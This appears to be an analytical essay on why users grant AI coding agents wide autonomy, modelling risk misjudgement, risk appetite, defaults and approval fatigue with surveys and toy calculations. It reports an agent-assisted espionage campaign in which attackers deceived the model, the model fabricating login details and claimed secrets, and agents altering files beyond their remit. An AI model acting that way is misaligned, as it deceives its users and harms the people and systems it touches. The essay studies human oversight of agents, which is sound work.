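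At a 4% failure rate, B gains £30 a night on average and the client loses £60, so together they are £30 worse off. If a thousand freelancers do the same for one night, they save time worth £50,000 and cause about forty failures costing £80,000, of which their clients pay £60,000. The freelancers needn't be unusual people. Everybody in B's position makes the same choice because it's profitable for them.

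Most people care at least a little about their clients, and a client who loses £1,500 may take their business elsewhere. Such reasons lead B to count more of the client's loss. But a 4% chance of failure would still be worth it to B unless B gave the client's losses at least half the weight of B's own.

The same mechanism can make people too cautious. An employee who is blamed for an agent's mistakes, while the company benefits from its speed, will supervise it more closely than the company would want. Choudhuri and colleagues found some evidence that responsibility has this effect. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, with the odds falling by 18% for each standard deviation increase in accountability. One said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But feeling accountable didn't reliably affect whether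 developers would let AI proceed without their approval, which is what matters for wide autonomy.

User C counts the client's £1,500 in full but has a taste for risk that the client may not share. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss Buchak's principle that, when you decide on behalf of others, you should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be unless you know their attitude to risk. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver finds that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off without them, but not to fix them and arrive late, even if it turns out that everybody would have preferred to go. By that standard, C should have asked the client.

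Clatterbuck and colleagues aren't convinced that the two errors are so unequal. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client deprives the client of a chance at higher returns, and lost gains are losses of the same kind of value. Treating them as less important already assumes a cautious attitude to risk. They still consider some risk-taking reckless, meaning that a person knows about the risk to others and doesn't take adequate precautions. A negligent person doesn't know about the risk, although perhaps they should. Somebody who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, and somebody who never has them checked is negligent. By this distinction, user A, who put the chance of failure at 1%, may have been negligent, while B was reckless.

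### Users who want something else

Some users approve every step for reasons that have little to do with danger. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were less willing to let AI make the decisions in work they identified with, and one explained, "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming." *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 people in the United States in which those who worried about losing personal fulfilment also wanted less automation. For such people the benefit b is small, or even negative, because the agent would take away the part they like. A user who just wants the job finished looks bold by comparison, even if both judge the risks the same way and are equally willing to take them.

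Other users want to do harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the attackers deceived it about the purpose of the work.

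Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in each hacking campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. The company is reporting on misuse of its own product, but even if its figures are somewhat inaccurate, the attackers delegated most of the operation.

Like user D, the attackers wanted the damage, so an error about risk doesn't explain that choice. Better information about the agent could even have made them bolder. Anthropic says the model sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secrets that were in fact public, and describes such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Attackers, like honest users, become more willing to delegate as agents become more reliable. The few decisions that the attackers kept for themselves presumably protected the campaign, since they had no reason to protect its targets.

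The unilateralist's curse may also affect the members of a hostile group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. They suggest that the bosses might sincerely believe they are serving the common good, and so defer to one another instead of acting alone. The cartel would then last longer, and everyone else would be worse off. Getting people to pool their judgement about an AI agent therefore helps others only if others can accept the group's aims.

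Hostile users are probably a tiny share of the people who grant wide autonomy, and their choices do little to explain why two ordinary developers choose different settings. But they are not an isolated case. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, although the labels don't show how much autonomy each group gave its agents.

### Agents that share their user's appetite

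A user's appetite for risk could affect what an agent does with its autonomy, as well as whether the user grants it. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who agree that a new restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the dull one. To choose as they would, an AI assistant planning dinner for either of them would need to know that person's attitude to risk as well as their taste in food and the odds of getting a table.

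They contrast a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, with an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. Users of such a tool might still choose from a few versions, as they choose between conservative and aggressive pension funds.

The case for proxies is strongest when the agent represents the user, for instance by sending emails in their name. It also depends on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. Suppose your financial adviser secretly gambled your pension and won. You have lost nothing you care about if you were cautious only to protect your money. But if it mattered to you that nobody took such risks with your savings, the adviser has harmed you, and so would an agent that did the same.

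Clatterbuck and colleagues mostly favour off-the-shelf tools, partly because the ways of measuring a person's risk attitude are too crude and inconsistent for an agent to copy it accurately. Another reason is that some users are reckless. An investment agent fitted to an extreme gambler might put everything into lottery tickets. Even a cautious user can end up with a dangerous agent if the agent is cautious about the wrong thing. In their example, a passenger hates being late, so the self-driving car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because that gives the best chance of arriving on time.

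An agent fitted to user C would take C's appetite for risk into account a second time. Suppose it takes shortcuts that save another £30 worth of time but raise the chance of failure from 4% to 6%. With a λ of 0.5, C's result rises from +£10 to +£20, so C is happy with the change, but the average outcome for C and the client together falls from −£30 to −£40. Wide autonomy would then be riskier when C grants it than when a neutral user does, even with the same software and setting.

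Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry about people who don't share that appetite. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles an hour over the limit, and careful drivers have to keep up because going much slower is also dangerous. If bold agents become common in some market, cautious people may have to accept more risk than they want in order to take part.

### What better information can't change

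The best argument that risk tolerance matters is that even if millions of users all knew the facts, some would still accept more risk than others.

In a simple model of the website task, the benefit is £50, the loss is £2,000, the true chance of failure is 4%, and every user counts the whole loss. A user who knows the true chance of failure grants autonomy only if their λ is below 0.625 (£50 divided by the expected loss of £80). Suppose the typical user has a λ of 1.5 and about two thirds of users fall between 0.9 and 2.5, so that most are cautious, as in the lottery experiments. Suppose also that users' estimates of the chance of failure are scattered around 4%, with as many too high as too low.

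| Typical error in users' estimates | Share granting autonomy if everyone has λ = 1.5 | Share granting autonomy if λ varies |
|---|---|---|
| Out by a factor of 2.7 | 19% | 22% |
| Out by a factor of 1.6 | 4% | 11% |
| Out by a factor of 1.3 | 0.02% | 6% |
| None | 0% | 4% |

If everyone has the same appetite for risk, they all eventually keep the prompts as their information improves. If appetites vary, 4% of people, or 40,000 in a million, still grant autonomy even when everybody has the right figure for the risk. In a team of twenty with one shared database, there would be a 56% chance that at least one member did so. For a task with a 12% chance of failure, the share falls to about forty people in a million.

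The figures depend on the assumed spread of λ, especially on some people being very bold (having a very low λ). If nobody's λ were below 0.7, for example, fully informed users would all keep the prompts on for this task. The lottery experiments make a bold minority plausible, but they used small prizes, and people become more cautious as real stakes rise.

The argument also doesn't show that willingness to take risks is the main reason people grant wide autonomy today. In the first row of the table, 22% of users grant it, and accurate information would reduce that to 4%. Even if some people will always accept more risk, most of the users who grant wide autonomy now may have misjudged it.

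### Whether appetite is really misjudgement

One objection is that people who say they don't mind the risk may not believe anything will go wrong. Choudhuri and colleagues quote a developer who reported a high tolerance for risk and wanted AI to take over development because, with clear instructions, "the actual implementation shouldn't require too much oversight". That reason is an opinion about how reliable AI is, so it belongs in p, not λ. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who trusted the AI more also wanted more automation, and trust is at least partly a belief about how well the AI will do the job.

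In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants used an AI chat assistant at least as often for deletions as for updates (an average of 0.39 chat interactions against 0.25), although the hypothesis was that they would use it less for operations that could do more damage. How much they used it depended more on the person than on the operation. General trust in machines fits this result better than a steady appetite for risk, because someone with that appetite and accurate estimates of the risk should still hold back more when the stakes are higher. This is only one experiment, though, and participants may have handled the riskier operations by using the assistant more carefully rather than less often.

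People may also misjudge their own appetite for risk. Holt and Laury found that participants chose more cautiously between lotteries for real money than for imaginary money, and that raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. They seemed unable to imagine how careful they would be with real money. A user who switches off an agent's approval prompts is in a similar position, because they save time now but can only imagine the loss. If they regret the choice after a failure, without having learned anything new about the odds, they misjudged their own appetite for risk.

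But the lottery experiments are also the best reply to the objection. The chance of every prize was printed in front of the participants, so they had no risk to estimate, and they still differed widely. Some of that may be confusion, since the lists of choices are demanding and people make mistakes with probabilities. It is hard to believe that confusion explains all of it, given that people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks go some way towards predicting what they do with real money. (How users perceive the risks of agents in particular is a separate question, on which there is other research.)

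Willingness to take risks may also lead people to misjudge them. User C would accept any chance of failure up to 5%, so C has little reason to find out whether the true figure is 2% or 4%. A cautious user has more reason to check, because the answer might change their decision. Bold users could therefore know less about the risks than cautious ones, but correcting their misjudgements would often not change what they did.

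## The case that tasks, defaults and fatigue explain most of the difference

The four developers so far have all had the same website, the same agent and the same £50 of saved time, but real users' situations differ. One user runs an agent on a spare copy of a project, while another lets the same agent work on a live database. Their products may have different default settings, and one user may be answering the third permission prompt of the day while the other is answering the three-hundredth. Two people who estimate the risk alike and accept the same amount of it could therefore still end up with very different settings.

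### A sandbox and a live system

On the client's live website, an expected loss of £80 was enough to make a risk-neutral user keep the prompts. In a container with a spare copy, the same failure might cost £20 of somebody's time. At a 4% chance of failure, the expected loss is 80p, so granting wide autonomy for a £50 benefit leaves a risk-neutral user £49.20 ahead. A user who gives risk three times the neutral weight is still £47.60 ahead. With the same benefit and chance of failure, a risk-neutral user breaks even at a loss of £1,250, so differences in the loss alone can lead equally informed and equally cautious people to make different choices.

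Practitioners say they behave like this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and based a survey on the recurring answers. Another 115 practitioners completed it. Eight of the 115 said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so the questions about prompts cover the other 107.

| What respondents said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
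| More willing to grant access in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing when the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less willing to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access (control of the whole computer) | 56.1% |
| More careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

Most of these answers vary with how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Few people seem to be bold or careful about every action. The same respondent can let an agent read a file but refuse to share a password.

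The sample is a weak basis for exact percentages, though. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, and asked interviewees to pass the survey on, so people with strong views about permissions are probably over-represented. The answers are also self-reported and not fully consistent. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Respondents ticked statements from a list, so the 69% who didn't tick "more careful at work" may include people who only use agents at work.

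### Whether the task or the person matters more

The evidence mostly suggests that the autonomy people give agents varies more from person to person on the same task than from task to task. If stakes explained most of the difference, we would expect the reverse.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers tasks well beyond programming. Its respondents had all used AI before, and each was asked about nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average ranged from 2.40 for travel to 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 32% wanted no automation.

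The task matters, but people disagreed far more within each area than the areas differed on average. In personal finance, 19% wanted the AI to do nothing and 17% wanted it to do everything. The published averages imply that differences between the nine areas account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between the five tasks in each area, and chance. How much respondents thought a task affected other people's well-being didn't predict their answers once the analysis allowed for trust and other factors. All the scenarios were hypothetical, and wanting an AI to do all of a task isn't the same as letting it act without asking. Some respondents to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* wanted an agent to do the work but check with them first. One would have it coordinate appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming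 any appointment".

*Delegating or Doing?* observed the actual behaviour of 73 students as they carried out 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and users. Twenty-three students worked by hand, and 50 also had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them. Lasting differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, while the type of operation had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.086, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time).

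However, this was a test website, where deleting the wrong post would have had no consequences for the students, so the experiment can't reveal much about how people respond to harm. *Delegating or Doing?* itself treats the result on risk as inconclusive.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who make serious use of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The autonomy these developers reported granting varied much more between developers than between development activities, which fits the lasting differences between developers that Choudhuri and colleagues found at Microsoft.

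That still doesn't rule out the argument from stakes, because a person's circumstances can be as lasting as their character. Suppose one developer always works in a container and gives an agent wide autonomy for testing, debugging and documentation, while another always maintains a hospital's live records and gives it little for any of them. A survey of this kind will record a large difference between developers and almost none between activities, even though the stakes caused the difference. Only the student experiment avoids this problem, because everybody in it used the same website, so the differences must have come from the students themselves.

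I think stakes probably affect how much people delegate strongly at the extremes, such as a sealed container or root access, and much less across ordinary tasks. For those tasks, people seem to delegate as much as they usually do.

### Where users start

Some of that habit may come from the product's default settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the program's older default as "purposefully conservative" because the user had to approve every command and file change. When auto mode replaced it on the main paid plans in August 2026, a subscriber who had never touched the settings went from approving each command to granting wide autonomy, with no change in their risk estimate, risk appetite or work. Customers on the Enterprise plan and those using Anthropic's programming interface at first kept the old default. For a while, two people doing identical work could have different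 settings because their employers paid for the program in different ways.

It is hard to say how much of the variation comes from defaults. Many users had already moved away from the old default. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do practically anything.

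So most people did not keep entirely to the careful default. But that default interrupted them constantly. Users have much less reason to change a default that leaves them alone, and some may stay in auto mode who would never have sought it out. Anthropic published the figures a week before auto mode became the default. It would be informative to compare the same users' settings before and after the switch, leaving out those who had already chosen a default for themselves.

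The student experiment hints at the opposite. Half of the students with an assistant were told to rely on it as much as possible, but they used it only modestly more than the others. *Delegating or Doing?* concludes that a default would do no better at producing uniform use. I doubt that follows, because obeying the instruction took effort on every task, whereas a default takes effect when the user does nothing.

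When a user accepts a default without thinking, the company that set it has made the judgement about risk. The company estimates how likely failures are and decides how many are tolerable for everyone who doesn't change the setting. An error in that judgement would affect all of those users at once, so it would resemble a shared bias more than the scattered errors behind the unilateralist's curse. The company's interests also differ from its users'. Anthropic reports that customers in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, which makes its product more valuable, while much of the loss from a deleted database would fall on the customer. A user's apparent boldness may therefore reflect a default set by a company that counts only part of the loss.

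### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic's engineers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The usual evidence for it is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Salerno and colleagues, among others, cite. It comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, which doesn't give the period, number of users or method. By August 2026 the company was giving the figure as 97%. We don't know how Anthropic counted each time, so we can't treat the difference as a trend.

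Both figures show that refusals are rare, but not that users approve requests without reading them. Suppose users ought to refuse 3% of an agent's requests. A user who reads every request and judges perfectly will approve 97%, and one who clicks without looking will approve 100%. An average of 97% is therefore what we would see if everyone were careful. The figure also leaves out requests that users have exempted with "don't ask again" and nearly everything that happens in bypass mode, so it describes only the people who kept their prompts and the requests they still see.

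Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its single actions. This shows that users are willing to reject what an agent proposes, but somebody who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different way of doing the work.

The company's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Each tester worked through a coding session in a test environment, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

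That fall looks like fatigue, although people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker clickers from the start. The bigger failure came before fatigue had much time to build up, since about 83% of the testers approved the command even early on. Perhaps they were already used to clicking through prompts at work. They also had nothing of their own at stake, so the exact rates may not carry over to people working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing human approval with its classifier.

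Another reason for the early failures is that prompts can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the user's review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Reading such a prompt closely tells people very little, so they have less reason to keep doing it.

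In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said of having three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything."

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a slower version of the same change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. They approved 30% of the agents' proposed changes in the first half of their reviews and 37% in the second half. Their comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient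 in general. But Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If it improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and perhaps to comment less.

### Whether these causes collapse into misjudgement or appetite

A defender of the two earlier explanations could reply that tasks and tiredness only change the numbers in the rule, and that the user's beliefs and attitudes still determine every choice.

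For stakes, the reply works only when the user is wrong about them. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. That user had misjudged how much a mistake could affect. A developer who gives an agent wide autonomy inside a container that really is sealed has not misjudged the risk and need not be more willing to take risks. This part of the variation is therefore separate from both explanations and needs no remedy.

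Fatigue is harder to classify. If the interviewee who "stopped caring" concluded from a run of harmless requests that the next one would be harmless too, they have a risk estimate, which may be too low, and they belong with user A. Other people don't estimate the risk of the request in front of them at all. They might know that agents sometimes delete the wrong thing, and would spot the danger if somebody made them look. Telling them the true failure rate wouldn't help, because they don't apply it to the prompt they are clicking on.

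Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that this kind of lapse is common among otherwise careful people. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A strong appetite for risk should make people careless about both. They may believe that code is where the danger lies, which would be a misjudgement, since a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. But developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole story. (Heavier users may both hear about more incidents and see more prompts.)

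People who turn the prompts off because there are too many look more like user C. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says they accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. This doesn't require an unusual appetite for risk. If each prompt takes ten seconds and the user's time is worth £60 an hour, 200 prompts cost £33 and ten cost less than £2. If the expected loss from turning prompts off is £20, a risk-neutral user would turn off the 200 and keep the ten. The two cases differ in b, the benefit of not having to approve each step.

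Fatigue also changes the value of the prompts. In the website example, suppose a developer who reads every prompt spends £50 of time and catches 90% of the agent's damaging actions. A developer who clicks through them spends £20 and catches 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers.

| What the developer does | Cost of time | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | £50 | £8 | £58 |
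| Clicks through the prompts | £20 | £69 | £89 |
| Turns the prompts off | £0 | £80 | £80 |

Reading the prompts is the best choice for a developer who can keep it up. A developer who can't is better off turning them off than continuing to approve them unread, and can reach that conclusion while estimating the risk accurately, being neutral toward risk and caring fully about the client. The last two developers in the table have opposite settings, but their agents are almost equally likely to damage the client's website.

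## Why a user's settings alone cannot reveal the reason

An agent's maker can record which setting each user picks, but in the website example developers A and B would pick the same one. A underestimates the risk and B leaves out the client's share of the loss, but both arrive at an expected loss of £20 and accept it to save time worth £50. They would also make the same choice as each other if the saving fell to £25 (both accept) or £15 (both refuse), or if a failure cost twice as much. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several explanations and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

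### How economists separate beliefs from preferences

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and many experimenters have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. Three want as much money as possible for themselves and three care equally about both players, and the types within each group have different beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer half, but two of those four are selfish and do so because they expect a low offer to be rejected.

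Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, so that any remaining differences must come from preferences. Manski calls this assumption often "implausible in the extreme". A researcher who assumed that user A knew the true 4% would wrongly conclude that A gives risk only a quarter of the normal weight, when A is neutral about risk and has the wrong figure. Manski proposes asking people what probabilities they have in mind and combining the answers with their choices.

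Another remedy is to offer people more than two options. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households choosing insurance deductibles (the part of a claim that the household pays itself). Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making a claim and would pay up to $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. It may be neutral about risk but act as though the chance were 10%, or it may have the right figure and dislike risk. The amount it would pay for a further cut, from $500 to $250, distinguishes the two explanations. A risk-neutral household that acted on the 10% figure would pay up to $25, while a risk-averse one with the right figure would pay only $18.61, because for a risk-averse person each extra dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

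The same method could work for agents. Take the cautious user from earlier, who has £2,100, values money logarithmically and correctly believes that the agent has a 1% chance of causing a £2,000 loss. This user would want about £56 of benefit before granting autonomy, and so would a risk-neutral user who wrongly believes the chance is 2.8%. If a failure cost only £200, the mistaken user would want £5.60 and the cautious one about £2.10. This works only because the cautious user minds large losses more than proportionally. If a user's attitude to risk is a plain multiplier, like λ in the rule for granting autonomy, then λ and p always appear multiplied together, and changing the stakes cannot separate them.

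Barseghyan and colleagues found that households acted as though small risks were much larger than they were, treating a 2% chance of a claim as 8% and a 5% chance as 11%. They couldn't tell whether the households believed the higher figures or knew the true ones and gave them extra weight, as people do in some theories of choice. Similarly, in the earlier table of risk attitudes, the user with r(p) = p² treats a 99% chance of success as 98%, just as a neutral user would who thinks the agent fails 2% of the time. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that the difference matters for policy, because teaching people about their risks makes sense if they have misperceived them and may make no sense otherwise.

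A companion article, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (2013), shows that choices with only two outcomes can never settle this question, but choices with several outcomes sometimes can. Suppose an agent might delete a file or leak a password. Someone who overestimates the chance of a leak will do so however harmful a leak would be. Someone who puts extra weight on the worst outcome will focus on whichever accident would be worse.

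Racetracks take bets on combinations of results as well as on the winner, which let Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, compare two explanations of a long-standing puzzle. In records of 6.4 million starts in American horse races, bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on favourites lost 5.5%. Bettors may enjoy risk, or they may overestimate tiny chances, and simple bets on the winner fit both explanations equally well. But the two predict different prices for bets on which horses will come first and second, and the prices fitted misperception better. (Snowberg and Wolfers accept that what they call misperception could also be a preference for certain gambles.)

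The evidence from health insurance also leans towards beliefs. Ericson, Kircher and colleagues (2020) prove in *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* that one yes-or-no choice from one menu can't rule out that everybody has the same preferences, or that everybody faces the same risk. Using the richer menus of the Massachusetts insurance exchange, they found that differences in perceived risk alone could explain which plans people bought, whereas differences in preferences alone could not. But some people really are sicker than others, so perceived risks would differ even if nobody made a mistake.

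Researchers can infer much less from a user's agent settings than from a choice of insurance plan. An insurer states the price of each deductible, but a user moving from auto mode to bypass mode has to guess how much time the change saves and how much danger it adds. A maker's records of actual failures wouldn't solve this, because they show what the risk was, not what the user believed it to be.

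Some choices do reveal a mistake. Ericson and colleagues cite research in which people bought health plans that were worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health, and did so less often when they had clearer information. No attitude to risk explains such a purchase. The equivalent for agents would be a user who lets an agent act freely on a live database when an identical copy is available at no extra cost or effort. Unless that user wants the damage, they have misunderstood something. Such clear cases are probably rare, because copies usually take some effort to set up.

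### A model with both error and appetite

Most bold users probably have some misjudgement and some appetite for risk, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes. Give user i a score

score = V* + e + a

and let the user grant wide autonomy if it is positive. V* is the score of a risk-neutral user who knows the facts and counts the whole loss, and it is the same for everyone. The estimation error is e, which is normally distributed around zero with variance σ². The appetite for risk is a, which is independent of e and normally distributed around zero with variance τ². Here a also covers any part of the loss that the user ignores because somebody else would bear it.

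This is the earlier rule written in logarithms, which turn its multiplication into addition. On the website task, V* is the natural logarithm of £50 divided by £80, or −0.47. A underestimates the risk by a factor of four, so A's e is 1.39. B ignores three quarters of the loss, so B's a is 1.39. Both score 0.92.

The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. The share of users who grant autonomy is therefore

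Φ(V* ÷ √(σ² + τ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and variance 1 falls below x. The two variances appear only as a sum, so the share reveals nothing about how they divide. The table sets V* to −1, which means that the expected loss is about 2.7 times the benefit.

| Variance of error (σ²) | Variance of appetite (τ²) | Share granting autonomy | Average part of the boldest user's excess due to error | Share granting once everyone knows the true risk |
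|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 24% | all | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 24% | half | 16% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 24% | a fifth | 21% |
| 0 | 2 | 24% | none | 24% |

A user's excess, the distance between their score and V*, is e + a, the sum of their error and their appetite. On average, error makes up σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the excess. If σ and τ are equal, error and appetite are interchangeable, so each contributes half on average. If τ is twice σ, appetite has four times the variance of error, so we can treat it as the sum of four independent pieces that each vary as much as error does. Error is then one of five interchangeable pieces and contributes a fifth on average. The same reasoning covers other ratios.

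With 1,000 users and σ = τ = 1, the highest score is on average about 4.6 above V*, because the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24 and the standard deviation of the excess is √2. Error and appetite each contribute about 2.3. Under the original rule, the boldest user thinks the chance of failure is about a tenth of the true figure, and then gives the resulting loss about a tenth of its normal weight.

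In this example, about 55% of the people who grant autonomy would stop if they learned the true risk, but this share need not match error's share of the excess, which is half. The boldest of the 1,000 users would lose 2.3 points and still have a score of about +1.3, so they would have roughly a 96% chance of carrying on. Learning the true risk is less likely to change the boldest user's setting than a typical bold user's, even though the boldest user has usually made the larger mistake.

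### Why the most extreme users may be a different group

The half-and-half result holds at every level of boldness because error and appetite are both normally distributed. A normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values become rare very quickly. An excess of 10 is therefore far more likely to come from an error of 5 and an appetite of 5 than from an appetite of 10 and no error.

Suppose appetite still has a variance of 1 but has a heavier tail, following a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. An appetite of 10 is then only about 15 times rarer than an appetite of 5, while an error of 5 is still about 270,000 times rarer than an error of zero. So nearly everyone with an excess of 10 has an extreme appetite and an ordinary error.

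| Excess over V* | Users per million with at least this excess | Error's part if appetite is normal | Error's part if appetite has the heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 215,000 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 16,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 220 | 50% | 4% |

The second column shows the heavy-tailed case. Misjudgement accounts for two thirds of a moderately bold user's excess but almost none of the excess among the boldest few hundred in a million, even though error and appetite have equal variances throughout. The dominant reason can therefore differ between typical users and the most extreme ones.

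Probability theorists call this pattern the principle of a single big jump. According to *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015), a large sum of heavy-tailed variables usually comes from one large part, while in the light-tailed case both parts contribute equally. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of how AI training goes wrong when the reward is inaccurate, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version for two independent parts. If one part has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the other returns to its overall average as the total grows without limit. Here the other part is misjudgement, which averages zero, so the very boldest users would on average misjudge risk no more than anyone else.

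User D, who counts the loss as a gain, is the extreme case. The logarithm of a negative loss doesn't exist, but D's score is in effect infinite because no chance of failure is high enough to deter D. If one user in 10,000 were like D, the boldest hundred in a million users would all rank that high because of their intent, but they would make up about 0.04% of the people who grant autonomy.

Errors could also produce people like this, since somebody who believes that an agent can't fail will grant it autonomy whatever the stakes. If errors in judging risk had a heavier tail than willingness to take it, the users who grant the most autonomy would mostly be the most mistaken rather than the most willing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selecting the highest scores on a measure does mild damage when the measure's errors are normally distributed. When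 the errors follow a power law (a very heavy-tailed distribution), a higher score can even go with less of the thing being measured.

We can't tell from the lottery experiments which tail is heavier, because their lists had only ten choices and everyone beyond a certain level of boldness picks the riskier lottery from the start.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

Error and appetite are probably not independent. Someone with a large appetite for risk has less reason to check the facts, and may also prefer to believe that things will go well. Both would make bold people more optimistic. On the other hand, people who take many risks may learn from the accidents. If ρ is the correlation between e and a, error's part of the excess becomes

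(σ² + ρστ) ÷ (σ² + τ² + 2ρστ)

When σ and τ are equal, the share due to error is still half, whatever ρ is. When τ is twice σ, a correlation of +0.5 raises that share from 20% to 29%, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to zero.

Dependence between the two parts can matter more at the extremes. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the heavy-tailed part tends to be large when the other part is small. Among the highest totals, the other part then shrinks to its minimum instead of returning to its average. Kwa and colleagues say the parts don't seem to be independent in their own application either, so the last row of the table is best read as an illustration.

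The model also gives every user the same V*, though their tasks differ. If task safety varies as much as error and appetite do, and independently of both, error's share of the boldest user's excess falls from a half to a third. Finally, errors in the model average out to zero, which leaves out shared bias. If every user underestimated the risk by the same factor, all the scores would rise together and each user's excess over the average would stay the same, so comparing bold users with typical ones can't reveal a mistake they all make.

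### Where the explanations predict different behaviour

Asking what users would do if something changed reveals more about their reasons than looking at their settings. The table shows how users with only one of the two reasons should react.

| Reason for granting autonomy | Learns the true failure rate | Sees the average of other users' estimates | Has to pay the whole loss | Behaviour on other tasks |
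|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Restores prompts | Restores prompts | No change | Bold on some, careful on others |
| Shared bias | Restores prompts | No change | No change | Bold wherever the same belief applies |
| Risk appetite | No change | No change | No change | Bold on most |
| Ignoring external loss | No change | No change | Restores prompts | Bold where others bear the loss |
| Intent to harm | No change, or bolder | No change | Stops if the cost outweighs the appeal | Bold where there is a target |
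| A safer task | No change | No change | No change | Careful when the task is dangerous |

Only the column on other users' estimates distinguishes estimation error from shared bias. Bearing the whole loss changes nothing for A or C, because both already take all of it into account.

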